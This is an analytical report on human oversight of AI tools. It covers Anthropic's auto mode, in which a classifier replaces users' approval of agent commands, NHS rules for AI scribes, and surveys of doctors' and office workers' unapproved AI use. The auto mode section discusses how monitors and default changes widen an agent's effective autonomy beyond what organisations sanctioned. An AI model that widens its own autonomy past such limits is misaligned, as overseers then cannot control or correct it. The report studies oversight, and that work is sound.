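Auto mode went from an optional preview in March 2026 to the default on three of Anthropic's subscription plans in August. By late November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Manual approval is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law, and for most unattended automated runs.

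Auto mode can be seen as repairing a check that had already failed. If a quarter of sessions start with no prompts, and users in the rest catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, people stop about 10% of them overall (0.75 × 13.6%). This estimate assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and that the testers were typical, but even after a generous correction, most dangerous commands would still run. An automated check that stops between 83% and 93% of them is a large improvement. It also makes the records more accurate, because an auto mode session doesn't imply that a person read each command.

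Users who have already chosen a different starting mode keep it unless they accept the change, and Anthropic generally asks them only once. People who start every session with the prompts off need the change most, but many of them will presumably decline it. Gusto is a more encouraging case. Its engineers were tired of permission prompts and moving towards switching off the checks altogether, and auto mode gave them a better alternative. By Gusto's own count, about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block.

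Anthropic can also be seen as having changed the rule to match the habit, as Tesla may be doing with its reminders to watch the road. In its engineering post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still advises people to review such work themselves. But the default also applies to people who never read that advice, and Anthropic benefits when agents run for longer. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and teams that use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those changes need review too, and 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study already agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up.

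Auto mode also discourages a kind of supervision that had been working, because it nudges the agent to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, according to the current documentation. In February Anthropic called these questions an important form of oversight and found that Claude Code stopped to ask them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they do use some of these pauses to think. Anthropic's data don't show whether users read plans or results more carefully once the permission prompts are gone.

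For individual commands, the evidence favours calling the change a repair. The old check caught so little that replacing it gave up little human oversight, and Anthropic made the change openly, with a built-in way to return decisions to the user. Under the strict definition, it still widens the agent's autonomy, because a classifier's approval doesn't satisfy rules that require human approval. An organisation with such rules may not have chosen the change, since a vendor update can alter the default and raise the agent's effective autonomy above the sanctioned level while the written tier stays the same. Administrators can prevent this by fixing the starting mode or turning auto mode off, provided they notice the update's effect.

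Companies can also reserve human approval for the few actions that need it. Claude Code has rules that force a prompt even in auto mode, so a company could require approval only for changes to live systems, just as the best-designed hospital alerts interrupt only for the worst drug combinations. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company whose 550 employees all have Claude Code, the platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, set his auto mode not to approve any message to another person. "I personally don't like Claude to just act on my behalf," he told Vorwerck. Such settings don't cover agents that staff install without their employer's knowledge.

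## Doctors' use of AI tools their health service has not approved

An employer can set rules for the AI tools it supplies, but it has much less control over what doctors use on their personal phones. Some doctors in England's National Health Service (NHS) use AI tools that never went through its approval process for clinical software. Many use AI to write up consultations, and others ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

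### What an AI scribe does

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the software records the conversation, transcribes it and summarises the transcript, often following a template. Newer products do this with a large language model. Some also draft letters, suggest the standard codes that record a patient's condition, or fill in the electronic record.

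Summarising takes more judgement than transcribing because the model has to select the parts of the conversation that matter, which is why the Royal College of Physicians calls AI scribes "inference machines" in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* (2026). NHS England wants users to review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it, so the scribe is only allowed to write drafts. If a doctor saves a draft unread, the scribe has in effect written part of the medical record on its own.

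### The approval steps

A hospital or general practice in England is supposed to complete several steps before its staff use a scribe.

| Step | Who is responsible | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device registration | The manufacturer | Registering with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), if the product has a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment |
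| Clinical safety assessment | The supplier and the organisation, separately | Writing a safety case and a log of hazards, and planning how to monitor them |
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation | Working out how the tool uses and stores patients' data, on what legal basis, and what could go wrong |
| Local approval | The organisation, with its regional NHS board | Checking contracts, security and the connection to patient records, then training staff |

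Most of the work of approving a product falls to the individual organisation, so no product is approved everywhere at once. A scribe that one hospital has assessed is still unapproved at a practice that hasn't assessed it. NHS England therefore tells clinicians, in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, to check whether their own organisation has approved the product. It also limits pilots to four months and says that organisations mustn't use them to bypass the rules.

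### The scribe rules, 2025 to 2026

In its first guidance on ambient voice technology, published on 27 April 2025, NHS England told organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and complete the safety and data protection documents, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The UK government promoted the guidance as good news for overworked staff, promising tools that "bulldoze bureaucracy" in its press release *AI doctors' assistant to speed up appointments a 'gamechanger'*.

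Six weeks later, on 9 June, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to NHS organisations about AI scribes that didn't meet the standards. He said they were "still being widely used in clinical practice", through free trials or because individuals and organisations had bought them directly, as quoted in Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025). He told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with the suppliers, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025). Liability for using such a tool would fall on the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician. He also required any scribe that summarises to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers certify themselves.

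The letter told practices to follow a process that many couldn't easily complete. SSLMCs, which represents GPs (family doctors) locally, judged it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer. Practitioner-level training cost £475 and places were limited. Practices could ask their integrated care board, the regional NHS body, for help, but many boards couldn't yet provide it consistently. In Alter's terms, the approval process had become the obstacle, and a free trial was an easy way to avoid it.

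NHS England responded in October 2025 by inviting suppliers to join a registry if they had Class I registration, a current assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital products, and evidence of benefit in the NHS. The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026). It saves each hospital from hunting for the same documents, but it is weaker than its name suggests because suppliers certify themselves. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, officials check only that the paperwork is complete and don't endorse any product. The same page directs NHS organisations to deploy scribes "at pace", so staff were being told both to be careful and to hurry.

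More guidance on patients' data followed in March 2026. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that clinicians must tell patients when they are using a scribe and must stop if the patient objects. Clinicians also remain fully responsible for the record and must check and correct the scribe's output before adding it.

Then, on 29 July, the MHRA relaxed the position on registration. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, confirmed that some products are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft correspondence or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Tools that support diagnosis or treatment still count as medical devices. A scribe that broke the rules in June 2025 only because it lacked Class I registration could therefore meet them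 a year later with no change to its software. The MHRA was interpreting existing law, so NHS England had apparently asked for more in 2025 than the law required.

As with the shift from permission prompts to auto mode, the rule moved towards what people were already doing. The MHRA decided this openly and published its reasons, so it would be unfair to call it drift. The Royal College of Physicians objected that responsibility for mistakes would now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts.

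### A tier that depends on what the maker intends

The MHRA classifies AI scribes by their intended purpose, which it determines from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, three of which show how much the classification depends on intended purpose.

The first example is an AI scribe that summarises a consultation and gives the summary to the clinician to correct before saving it. It isn't a medical device. The second is the same product, but its advertising says it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". This claim makes it a medical device, although it does nothing different. The third saves its notes without requiring anyone to review them, then decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. It is also a medical device.

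If a doctor uses the first product and never reads the summaries, it handles the notes as the third product does. The MHRA wouldn't count this habit when classifying the product, because it classifies by what the maker intends and holds that misuse by users doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose. It does ask manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse. Even if the habit counted, the missing review wouldn't settle the classification by itself, because the third product also makes treatment decisions. Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy also depend on the maker's design, so they wouldn't reflect the doctor's habit either.

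### Whether the registry reduced unapproved use

There seems to be no published measurement of doctors' use of unapproved AI tools. The main surveys of British GPs date from 2025, before NHS England's registry of AI scribes existed, and nobody appears to have repeated them with the same questions since. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 27 scribes were in use in England by late August, eight more than the first registry listed. The additional eight may have been approved later, because NHS England had planned to reopen applications early in the year.

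A later survey would also have to account for the July rule change. If it still counted scribes without Class I registration as unapproved, it would mislabel some tools that now comply. If it used the new rule, unapproved use might appear to fall even if doctors' use of scribes had not changed.

A list may help, because it removes one excuse for picking a tool at random. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) found that GPs often chose tools because colleagues recommended them or companies marketed to them directly. But a listed product still needs local assessment, the step that practices struggled with. Listing also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, examined tests on simulated consultations and found that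 scribes the provincial government had recommended regularly produced wrong, incomplete or invented information.

### How many doctors use their own tools

The largest survey is *How are GPs using AI?* (2025), by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, working with the Royal College of General Practitioners. Of the 2,108 UK GPs surveyed, 28% used AI in their clinical work: 13% used only tools from their practice, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. So 15% of the GPs surveyed, just over half of those who used AI, used at least one tool they had found themselves.

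Among GPs under 35, 15% relied on AI tools they had obtained themselves, compared with 8% of those aged 55 or over. Tools supplied by a practice were more common among GPs aged 45 to 54 (15%) than among those under 35 (11%). GPs in deprived areas were less likely to use AI, particularly tools supplied by a practice.

In January 2025, 1,005 GPs registered with the website Doctors.net.uk answered an online survey about generative AI, and 25% said they used it in clinical practice. Of those users, 85% said their employer hadn't encouraged them to, but only 3% said their employer had forbidden it. The 3% are presumably included in the 85%, so about 82% of users had employers who had neither encouraged nor forbidden it.

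Most of this use therefore took place where the doctors knew of no rule from their employer. Many of them may not have known there was a procedure to depart from, so "workaround" is a stretch. Although nobody had told these doctors where the limit was, the lack of a local rule didn't make the use approved. National requirements still applied to whatever their organisation deployed, and patient confidentiality applied to everyone. The survey took place three months before NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes, and the share of doctors working without a local rule may have fallen since.

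Whether a GP broke the rules by using AI could also depend on where they worked. GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups said that some integrated care boards banned all AI while others encouraged safe use. Becks Fisher, a GP and the Nuffield Trust's research director, described a "wild west" of tools with no national regulation.

Scribes accounted for only some of the use. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, two months after the warning letter. It found that 14% were using a scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. The survey doesn't show how many of the 14% were using a scribe their practice had approved.

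*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, 2026) surveyed all 70 clinicians in a hospital medicine group at Emory University in Atlanta. The hospital neither endorsed nor blocked any AI tool. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (67%) used AI in clinical work. Bagla thinks this is probably too high, because people who don't use AI have less reason to answer a survey about it. If none of the 16 who didn't reply used AI, the true figure would be 51%. Most users said they used it for no more than a quarter of each type of task, but the question didn't make clear whether to count every patient or only those for whom the task arose.

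Of the 36, 28 said the tool they used most was OpenEvidence, a free service for American medical professionals that draws its answers from medical journals. Only four named ChatGPT. So these clinicians were choosing with some care, but Bagla points out that independent testing of OpenEvidence was limited and that a medical label could lead people to trust a tool more than the evidence supports.

Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports a much lower figure from a December 2025 survey of 518 health care providers and administrators. In that survey, 17% admitted using an unauthorised AI tool, and another 40% had come across one without using it. Wolters Kluwer sells an AI service for clinicians and advertises it at the end of the report, so it benefits if hospitals worry about free alternatives.

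The gap between 17% and 67% is probably due largely to the wording. Bagla asked clinicians at a hospital that had approved no AI tools whether they used AI at all. Wolters Kluwer asked people whether they had used something unauthorised, so answering yes meant both judging what the rules allowed and admitting to breaking them. A doctor who used a chatbot at a hospital that had never mentioned them could honestly say no. The two figures are not interchangeable, and neither measures how much the AI did unsupervised.

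### Why doctors use them

The most obvious reason doctors use unapproved AI tools is to save time. In the Nuffield Trust survey, 57% of the GPs who reported their tasks used AI for notes and other clinical documentation, and 28% used it to support clinical decisions. One senior GP in the focus groups estimated that an AI scribe saved about an hour of administration a day. GPs said they used the time saved mostly to rest and work less overtime, although the government hopes for more appointments. The doctor therefore benefits from an unapproved scribe the same day, while any data breach would mainly harm patients and the practice.

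Bagla's clinicians used AI differently, mainly for answering odd questions (32 of 36), listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests or treatments (31 each). Bagla suggests that health systems are buying AI to cut paperwork, while clinicians who choose their own tools want help with uncertainty. The Nuffield Trust's figures fit this explanation less well, because many GPs who chose their own tools probably wanted help with notes. Part of the difference may be that American hospital doctors can't simply connect an AI scribe to their hospital's record system.

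The most detailed account of doctors' motives is in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), in which Petersson, Irgang and colleagues analysed written answers from 357 doctors who used AI at work. The researchers had asked how AI had changed the doctors' work and what had influenced their decisions about it. They restarted the analysis to focus on unapproved tools after noticing that doctors were describing the use of ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices.

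Some doctors discussed difficult cases with ChatGPT as they would with a colleague. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Others used it for rare conditions or symptoms they found hard to interpret. One gave it complex radiology reports and had it write letters that patients could understand. Several had programmed their own tools. Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors were making up for gaps in the official systems, which offered no comparable help, and that a ban alone would not close those gaps.

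This is plausible but partly the researchers' interpretation. They didn't ask the doctors why they had used an unauthorised tool, and some doctors said they were simply curious. Every respondent already used AI, so the study can't show how common the practice was. The answers also date from December 2023 and January 2024, when hospitals had far fewer approved tools to offer. Clinical use of ChatGPT was unauthorised in a stronger sense in Sweden than in Atlanta. EU law requires an assessment before anyone uses software for diagnosis, and ChatGPT hadn't had one, so a Swedish hospital manager couldn't have authorised that use.

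Wolters Kluwer's respondents gave similar reasons. Almost half of those who used unapproved tools wanted to work faster, and a third had no approved tool or needed a feature the approved one lacked. These shares are based on fewer than 90 people, if only those who admitted using the tools answered. Among users of unapproved tools, 26% of providers cited curiosity, compared with 10% of administrators. Of all administrators surveyed, 42% strongly agreed that their organisation communicated its AI policies clearly, compared with 30% of providers. Administrators were also over three times as likely as providers to have helped write those policies.

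About 80% of GPs who used their own tools worried about professional liability, the same share as among GPs whose practice had supplied the tool. Among GPs who didn't use AI, 89% worried about it, so worry may put some people off. But telling doctors again that they are liable would mostly repeat what they already know.

### Harms shown and harms feared

The best-documented harm is errors in patients' notes. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients reported errors by AI scribes in their records. Stanciuc describes some of the cases. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result, and the patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage. Another replaced a drug's name with a similar one. A third recorded that a doctor told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which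 the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A fourth left out a consultant's advice to get a repeat prescription for migraine.

These cases show that errors get past the clinician and reach patients, but not how often, because Healthwatch heard about them only when a patient noticed and complained. It is also unclear whether the scribes were approved, so the cases are evidence about scribes in general. The Ontario tests also suggest that errors aren't limited to unapproved scribes, since the scribes tested were on a recommended list. A hospital that replaced every unapproved scribe with a registered one would still have to deal with wrong notes.

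Approval should have other benefits. A scribe connected to the patient record spares the doctor from copying and pasting, which NHS England says can introduce errors or put a note in the wrong place. An approved scribe also comes with a way to report mistakes, so other doctors can learn from near misses. A doctor using a private account may correct the note without telling anyone.

Most of the other harms are still fears. Patient data could leak from a private account, but none of the surveys of doctors documented a leak. Wolters Kluwer gives $7.42 million as the average cost of "AI security breaches" in health care, but its own text gives the same figure for the average security breach of any kind, so it is weak evidence of what unapproved AI costs. According to a review described in the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, patients may hold back about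 drug use or domestic abuse if software is listening, and doctors who stop writing notes may remember less. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, argue that GPs do much of their thinking while writing the note. These concerns apply to approved scribes as much as to unapproved ones.

### When a doctor's own check is enough

Every rule about AI scribes relies on the clinician to read the note. This is sensible because the clinician heard what the patient said. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the consultation should notice if it mentions Prozac when nobody did. A doctor who checks the note this way has supervised the scribe properly, even if the hospital does not know about the tool.

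The check works less well for omissions. A note without the advice about migraine medicine looks complete, so the doctor has to remember what is missing. Delay makes this harder, since a doctor who reviews twenty notes at the end of the day has to recall twenty conversations. The dropped "null" is a different problem, because the remaining sentence read normally. Only a doctor who compared it with the original result, or remembered that result clearly, would have noticed the error.

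Reading an AI scribe's notes carefully also takes up some of the time the scribe saves. Hassey and Gooch report that NHS England's supporting evaluation found savings of two to three minutes per consultation. If that figure doesn't already include a careful review, a doctor who spends one minute on it loses a third to a half of the saving. The workload that led the doctor to want a scribe also creates pressure to skim the notes. Nurses who trusted their barcode scanners stopped reading drug labels in much the same way.

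A chatbot's second opinion is harder to check than a clinical note, because doctors ask for second opinions when they are unsure. A doctor who asks about a rare condition may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. A list of possible diagnoses is safer than a single recommendation because the doctor can check each one against the patient, but the list may omit the right one. Bagla recommends treating AI answers as a starting point and confirming them in the original sources. A tool that gives references is therefore easier to supervise, provided the doctor opens them.

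Training might help, but in the January 2025 survey, 95% of GPs who used generative AI said they had received no professional training in it. Critics quoted in BMJ's *AI scribes* said the MHRA's decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

Even if a doctor checks an AI scribe's note perfectly, some things remain unsupervised. By the time the doctor reads the note, the recording may already be on a company's server, and nobody at the hospital has asked where that server is or who can see the recording. The hospital also can't learn from a check of one note that the scribe mistranscribes a particular accent, because someone would have to compare many notes to find that. The doctor's check can limit the AI's effective autonomy over one patient's record, but the hospital still lacks control over the tool.

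Knowing how often clinicians correct AI notes would settle much of this, but the surveys don't report it. The Nuffield Trust published the share of GPs who use AI and what they use it for. Bagla collected no data on whether the AI's answers were right or whether clinicians followed them. NHS England tells organisations to audit their notes, but its guidance gives no expected rate of correction.

A correction rate alone would be hard to interpret. If doctors changed 5% of notes, the scribe might be very accurate or the doctors might not be reading, and a 97% approval rate for permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way. A hospital could distinguish the two by running simulated consultations with a known error in each draft and counting how many doctors caught it, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. For real consultations, an auditor would need the recording to compare with the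 note. In its data guidance, NHS England says that organisations should normally delete recordings and transcripts once a clinician has verified the summary, though they may keep some to monitor performance. Deleting them protects patients' privacy, but if a doctor approves a note unread, an auditor may then have nothing to check it against.

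## Office workers' use of unapproved chatbots and agents

A doctor who uses an unapproved AI scribe is still responsible for the note, but office work rarely has such a safeguard. An employee can hand in a report that a chatbot drafted, and a manager who doesn't know this has no particular reason to look for a chatbot's mistakes. Office workers were bypassing their IT departments long before chatbots, and researchers have studied why for more than a decade.

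### Shadow IT before chatbots

According to the older research summarised in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), business units need tools faster than a central IT department can supply them, and cloud services and personal devices make it easy to get them elsewhere. The people who do so are rarely malicious. The hotel managers in Alter's case, for example, used the guest network to reach their customers. A review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have.

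Shadow IT puts company data with unknown providers and outside the usual security controls, but some researchers treat it as innovation that employers should channel instead of suppressing. One study traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after their organisations found them. Some phased the system out or replaced it, while others kept it and put either the IT department or the business unit in charge. Staff can therefore find a tool worth adopting before the IT department does, but the organisation can adopt it only after someone notices it.

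Criminologists had noticed that people who broadly accept a rule excuse themselves from it in particular cases. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, used this idea to explain why employees feel entitled to break security rules they know about, which slow official tools don't explain. An employee might think that the deadline left no choice, that nobody was harmed, or that the people who wrote the rule break it too. Siponen and Vance found that such excuses helped to predict whether employees intended to violate security policy. This is a problem for employers who rely on the threat of punishment, because people who have excused themselves don't think the punishment is meant for them.

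For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. As in Alter's theory, people weighed drawbacks against benefits, but they would also put only a limited amount of effort into compliance, and they started to skip rules once they had used it up. A new AI policy therefore draws on the same limited effort as password changes and training courses. Caldwell's *Shadow AI is the new shadow IT* (2026) describes a later study of 433 office workers that fits this idea. Clearer security policies reduced people's intention to get round the rules, and too many policies increased it. Like Siponen and Vance's work, that study measured intentions, which aren't always a good guide to what people do.

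### How many workers use unapproved AI

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran one of the largest surveys, questioning more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). They collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, so the data are now almost two years old. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, the findings about work come from the roughly 32,000 respondents who were workers, 58% of whom intentionally used AI in their jobs. Canale and Soulis report from the same study that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

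More recently, the software company PagerDuty commissioned a survey of 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, all in non-technical jobs at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Among those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used it when they believed company policy didn't allow it. The headline of PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) is misleading because it applies that figure to all office professionals. If 90% of the sample had ever used AI for work, for example, the true share would be 59%.

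Senior leaders are also overrepresented in the sample. PagerDuty reports that 79% of respondents used AI at least occasionally in their personal lives, including 90% of senior leaders and 64% of everyone below them. If *s* is the share of senior leaders in the sample, then 90*s* + 64(1 − *s*) = 79, so *s* is about 0.58. Senior leaders don't make up more than half the staff at any large company, and ordinary employees' answers might be quite different from the overall results.

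Results from other surveys vary widely. The identity software company Okta found that 52% of workers used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* gives 59%, from a survey of more than 1,000 US employees by the news site Cybernews. *The State of Shadow AI*, by the security company UpGuard, gives 81%. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries and found that 88% of those with an AI tool from their employer also used a personal one for work. Fewer than a fifth of the health staff in Wolters Kluwer's survey had used an unauthorised tool.

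| Survey | Who the percentage describes | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 health care providers and administrators | Using an unauthorised AI tool | 17% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries | Using AI in ways that contravene the employer's policies | 44% |
| Okta | Workers | Using AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 52% |
| Cybernews | More than 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools the employer hasn't formally approved | 59% |
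| PagerDuty | People at large companies who had used AI for work | Using AI while believing that policy didn't allow it | 66% |
| UpGuard | 1,000 employees | Using unapproved AI tools | 81% |
| Gartner | Employees whose employer supplies an AI tool | Also using a personal AI tool for work | 88% |

Much of the range comes from what each survey counted. Caldwell interviewed Aditya Gaur, who uses his own Gemini and Claude subscriptions for client work with his manager's sign-off, routine IT checks and a form approved by HR. He would count towards Gartner's 88% even though he isn't breaking any rules. An employee who puts confidential data into the company's own chatbot, against policy, would count in the Melbourne study but not in Okta's. PagerDuty's question, like Wolters Kluwer's, probably excluded rule-breaking that people weren't aware of. PagerDuty's figure is still higher than Okta's,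 partly because PagerDuty left out people who had never used AI for work.

Survey figures depend heavily on whom they leave out. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, which Canale and Soulis cite, 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI and 78% of those users brought their own tools. That is about 59% of all knowledge workers, but the 78% is more quotable. Most sponsors of these surveys sell security software or advice, so they have a reason to prefer the larger number. This doesn't make their data wrong, but it is a reason to check whom each percentage covers before comparing surveys.

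Measuring network traffic avoids relying on workers to admit which tools they use. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports that the security company Netskope found 47% of generative AI users going through personal accounts between October 2024 and October 2025. Caldwell reports Netskope's figure for employer-managed accounts as 62% of AI users. The two add up to 109%, so at least 9% of users must have had both. Verizon, also measuring traffic, found 67% of AI users on personal accounts on their work devices. Traffic data miss anyone using a chatbot on their own phone, and they can't distinguish Gaur's approved personal account from a forbidden one.

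PagerDuty comes closest to measuring unsupervised use. It found that 38% of respondents had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing it, but this doesn't show that the work went unchecked, because an employee can review a draft carefully and still not mention that AI helped write it.

### Managers who break their own rules

Senior people seem to use unapproved AI at least as much as their staff. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used it, compared with 59% of all employees. UpGuard also surveyed 500 security leaders, whose job includes enforcing the rules, and 88% used unapproved tools. Cybernews's thousand or so respondents can't have included many executives, so the 93% is imprecise, but the 34-point gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

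PagerDuty asked whether people would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they couldn't. Among senior leaders, 46% said yes, compared with 39% of the whole sample, which implies about 30% for everyone else given the sample's make-up. Senior leaders may be more likely to say yes because they write and summarise a great deal. Their authority may also play a part, since a manager who decides that a tool is fine can easily feel that the company has approved it.

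The example senior leaders set probably matters more than their own share of the risk. Of PagerDuty's respondents, 81% believed that leaders faced different AI rules, or different treatment under them, and 78% of the senior leaders agreed. Unequal treatment is one of the excuses Siponen and Vance described, and here the people who wrote the rules confirm it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from interviews with 32 senior people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees described staff who had taken their executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment before there were any rules. One interviewee admitted using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

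Most executives in Okta's research were confident in their own oversight, although half of workers were using unapproved tools.

### What unapproved AI costs

The most quoted figure for the cost of shadow AI comes from IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered data breaches. According to Canale and Soulis, one in five of these organisations reported a breach due to shadow AI, and those with high levels of it paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* credits the $670,000 figure to another company, Netwrix.

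The $670,000 is the difference in cost once a breach has happened. For a company with a hypothetical 5% chance of a breach in a given year, the expected extra cost would be 0.05 × $670,000, or $33,500 a year. Shadow AI might also make a breach more likely, which would raise this expected cost, but a study that includes only breached organisations can't show whether it does.

The extra cost may not be due to shadow AI. Companies with a lot of unapproved AI may be larger, or have weaker security generally, and either could make a breach more expensive. Expensive breaches could also appear to involve more shadow AI because investigators probably spend longer on them and so find more unapproved tools. Caldwell also reports from the IBM study that in 97% of incidents involving shadow AI, the company had no access controls for AI. But controls of any kind were uncommon in 2025, and without knowing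 how many companies lacked them and had no incident, it is impossible to tell how much they help.

Caldwell reports that Verizon's 2026 figures draw on 858,440 cases in which data-loss-prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving a company, flagged something on its way to a generative AI tool. Source code was the most common material. Verizon now ranks shadow AI as the third most common way that employees accidentally expose company data, after a fourfold rise in a year. These figures don't measure how much harm followed.

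The Australian interviewees described staff uploading engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots, and in one case code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach. At one organisation, monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. None of the 27 interviewees reported a serious incident, and one called the leaks "real benign stuff". Another reasoned that there was no compliance problem because no customer data had leaked. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think this lack of concern is dangerous. They argue that because each small leak causes no visible harm, organisations come to tolerate the practice without formally accepting the risk, which they call "governance drift". But the leaks may really have been minor, and the interviews are not enough to tell.

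### Whether an approved tool replaces the personal one

If staff use unapproved AI because the official tools are poor or missing, supplying good ones should reduce that use. Gartner's 88% figure looks like strong evidence that it doesn't. In Australia, Gartner (2026) found that employers supplied tools to 85% of the workers they expected to use AI, and that 86% also used personal ones.

These surveys were each taken at a single point in time, though, so they can't show how the approved tool affected use of personal tools. Someone who asked a personal chatbot fifty questions a week before the company bought a licence and now asks one is still among the 88%. Personal use may have fallen a great deal at some of these employers without changing the figure. Gartner also counted all personal tools, including permitted ones.

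People have reasons to keep their own accounts. Employees who used both their own tools and their employer's were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only the employer's, according to Gartner, though keener users may be better at saving time. Some of the people Caldwell interviewed found the company tool slow, heavily filtered or error-prone. Gaur stopped using his employer's tool after it broke the code of a client's whole website. Ariana Rodriguez thought her employer's Copilot was "perfectly capable" but preferred her own account because it held years of conversations about how she works, so a better official tool wouldn't give her a reason to switch.

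Timing matters for a similar reason. Several Australian organisations introduced approved tools, most often Microsoft Copilot, after staff had already settled on ChatGPT. Interviewees thought the approved tools had reduced the risk without fully replacing the unapproved ones. These are impressions, but staff habits probably do become harder to change while an employer spends a year choosing a tool.

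The most optimistic figure in circulation, an 89% fall in unauthorised use, comes from a TechRadar opinion piece by a director at the company Resilience. The article reports the fall at "one healthcare system" that replaced its AI ban with approved tools, but it doesn't name the system or a source, and gives no dates, staff numbers or method of measurement. Because the figure is an uncheckable anecdote about a single employer, it shouldn't serve as an estimate of what approved tools achieve. A fall that large is possible, since an employer with a total ban counts every use of AI as unauthorised, and some of the fall could come from approving what people were already doing.

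Netskope has a better measurement from the same industry. According to the software vendor Cognetryx, Netskope found that the use of personal AI accounts at work fell from 82% to 32% over a year in which health care organisations rolled out managed AI tools. If these are shares of AI users, the number of people on personal accounts may have fallen by much less than 61%, because approved tools attract new users. For example, if a hospital went from 100 AI users to 200, the number with personal accounts would fall from 82 to 64, or by 22%. The comparison also has no control group, and people who moved to their phones would appear to have stopped using personal accounts.

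Smaller cases suggest the same. Parallel Learning, an education company with more than 300 employees, found more than 40 outside AI services connected to company accounts. Its head of technology, Meryll Dindin, blocked a few, then gave staff several of the tools they wanted, including Claude and Gemini, along with an internal tool for sensitive data. He told Caldwell that monitoring showed staff moving their work to the supported tools as those tools improved. He gave no figures and was assessing his own programme.

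Approved tools therefore probably reduce unapproved use but seldom end it, and nobody has measured the reduction well. They also give the employer a contract with the supplier and a record of use. They don't make anyone read the output more carefully, and an employee who distrusted a free chatbot might well check the company's version less.

### What bans do

In 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. This is the standard example of a ban, but it mainly shows why companies impose them. There seems to be no published count of how many Samsung employees stopped using the tools. According to DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, roughly one in four organisations first reacted to generative AI with a ban.

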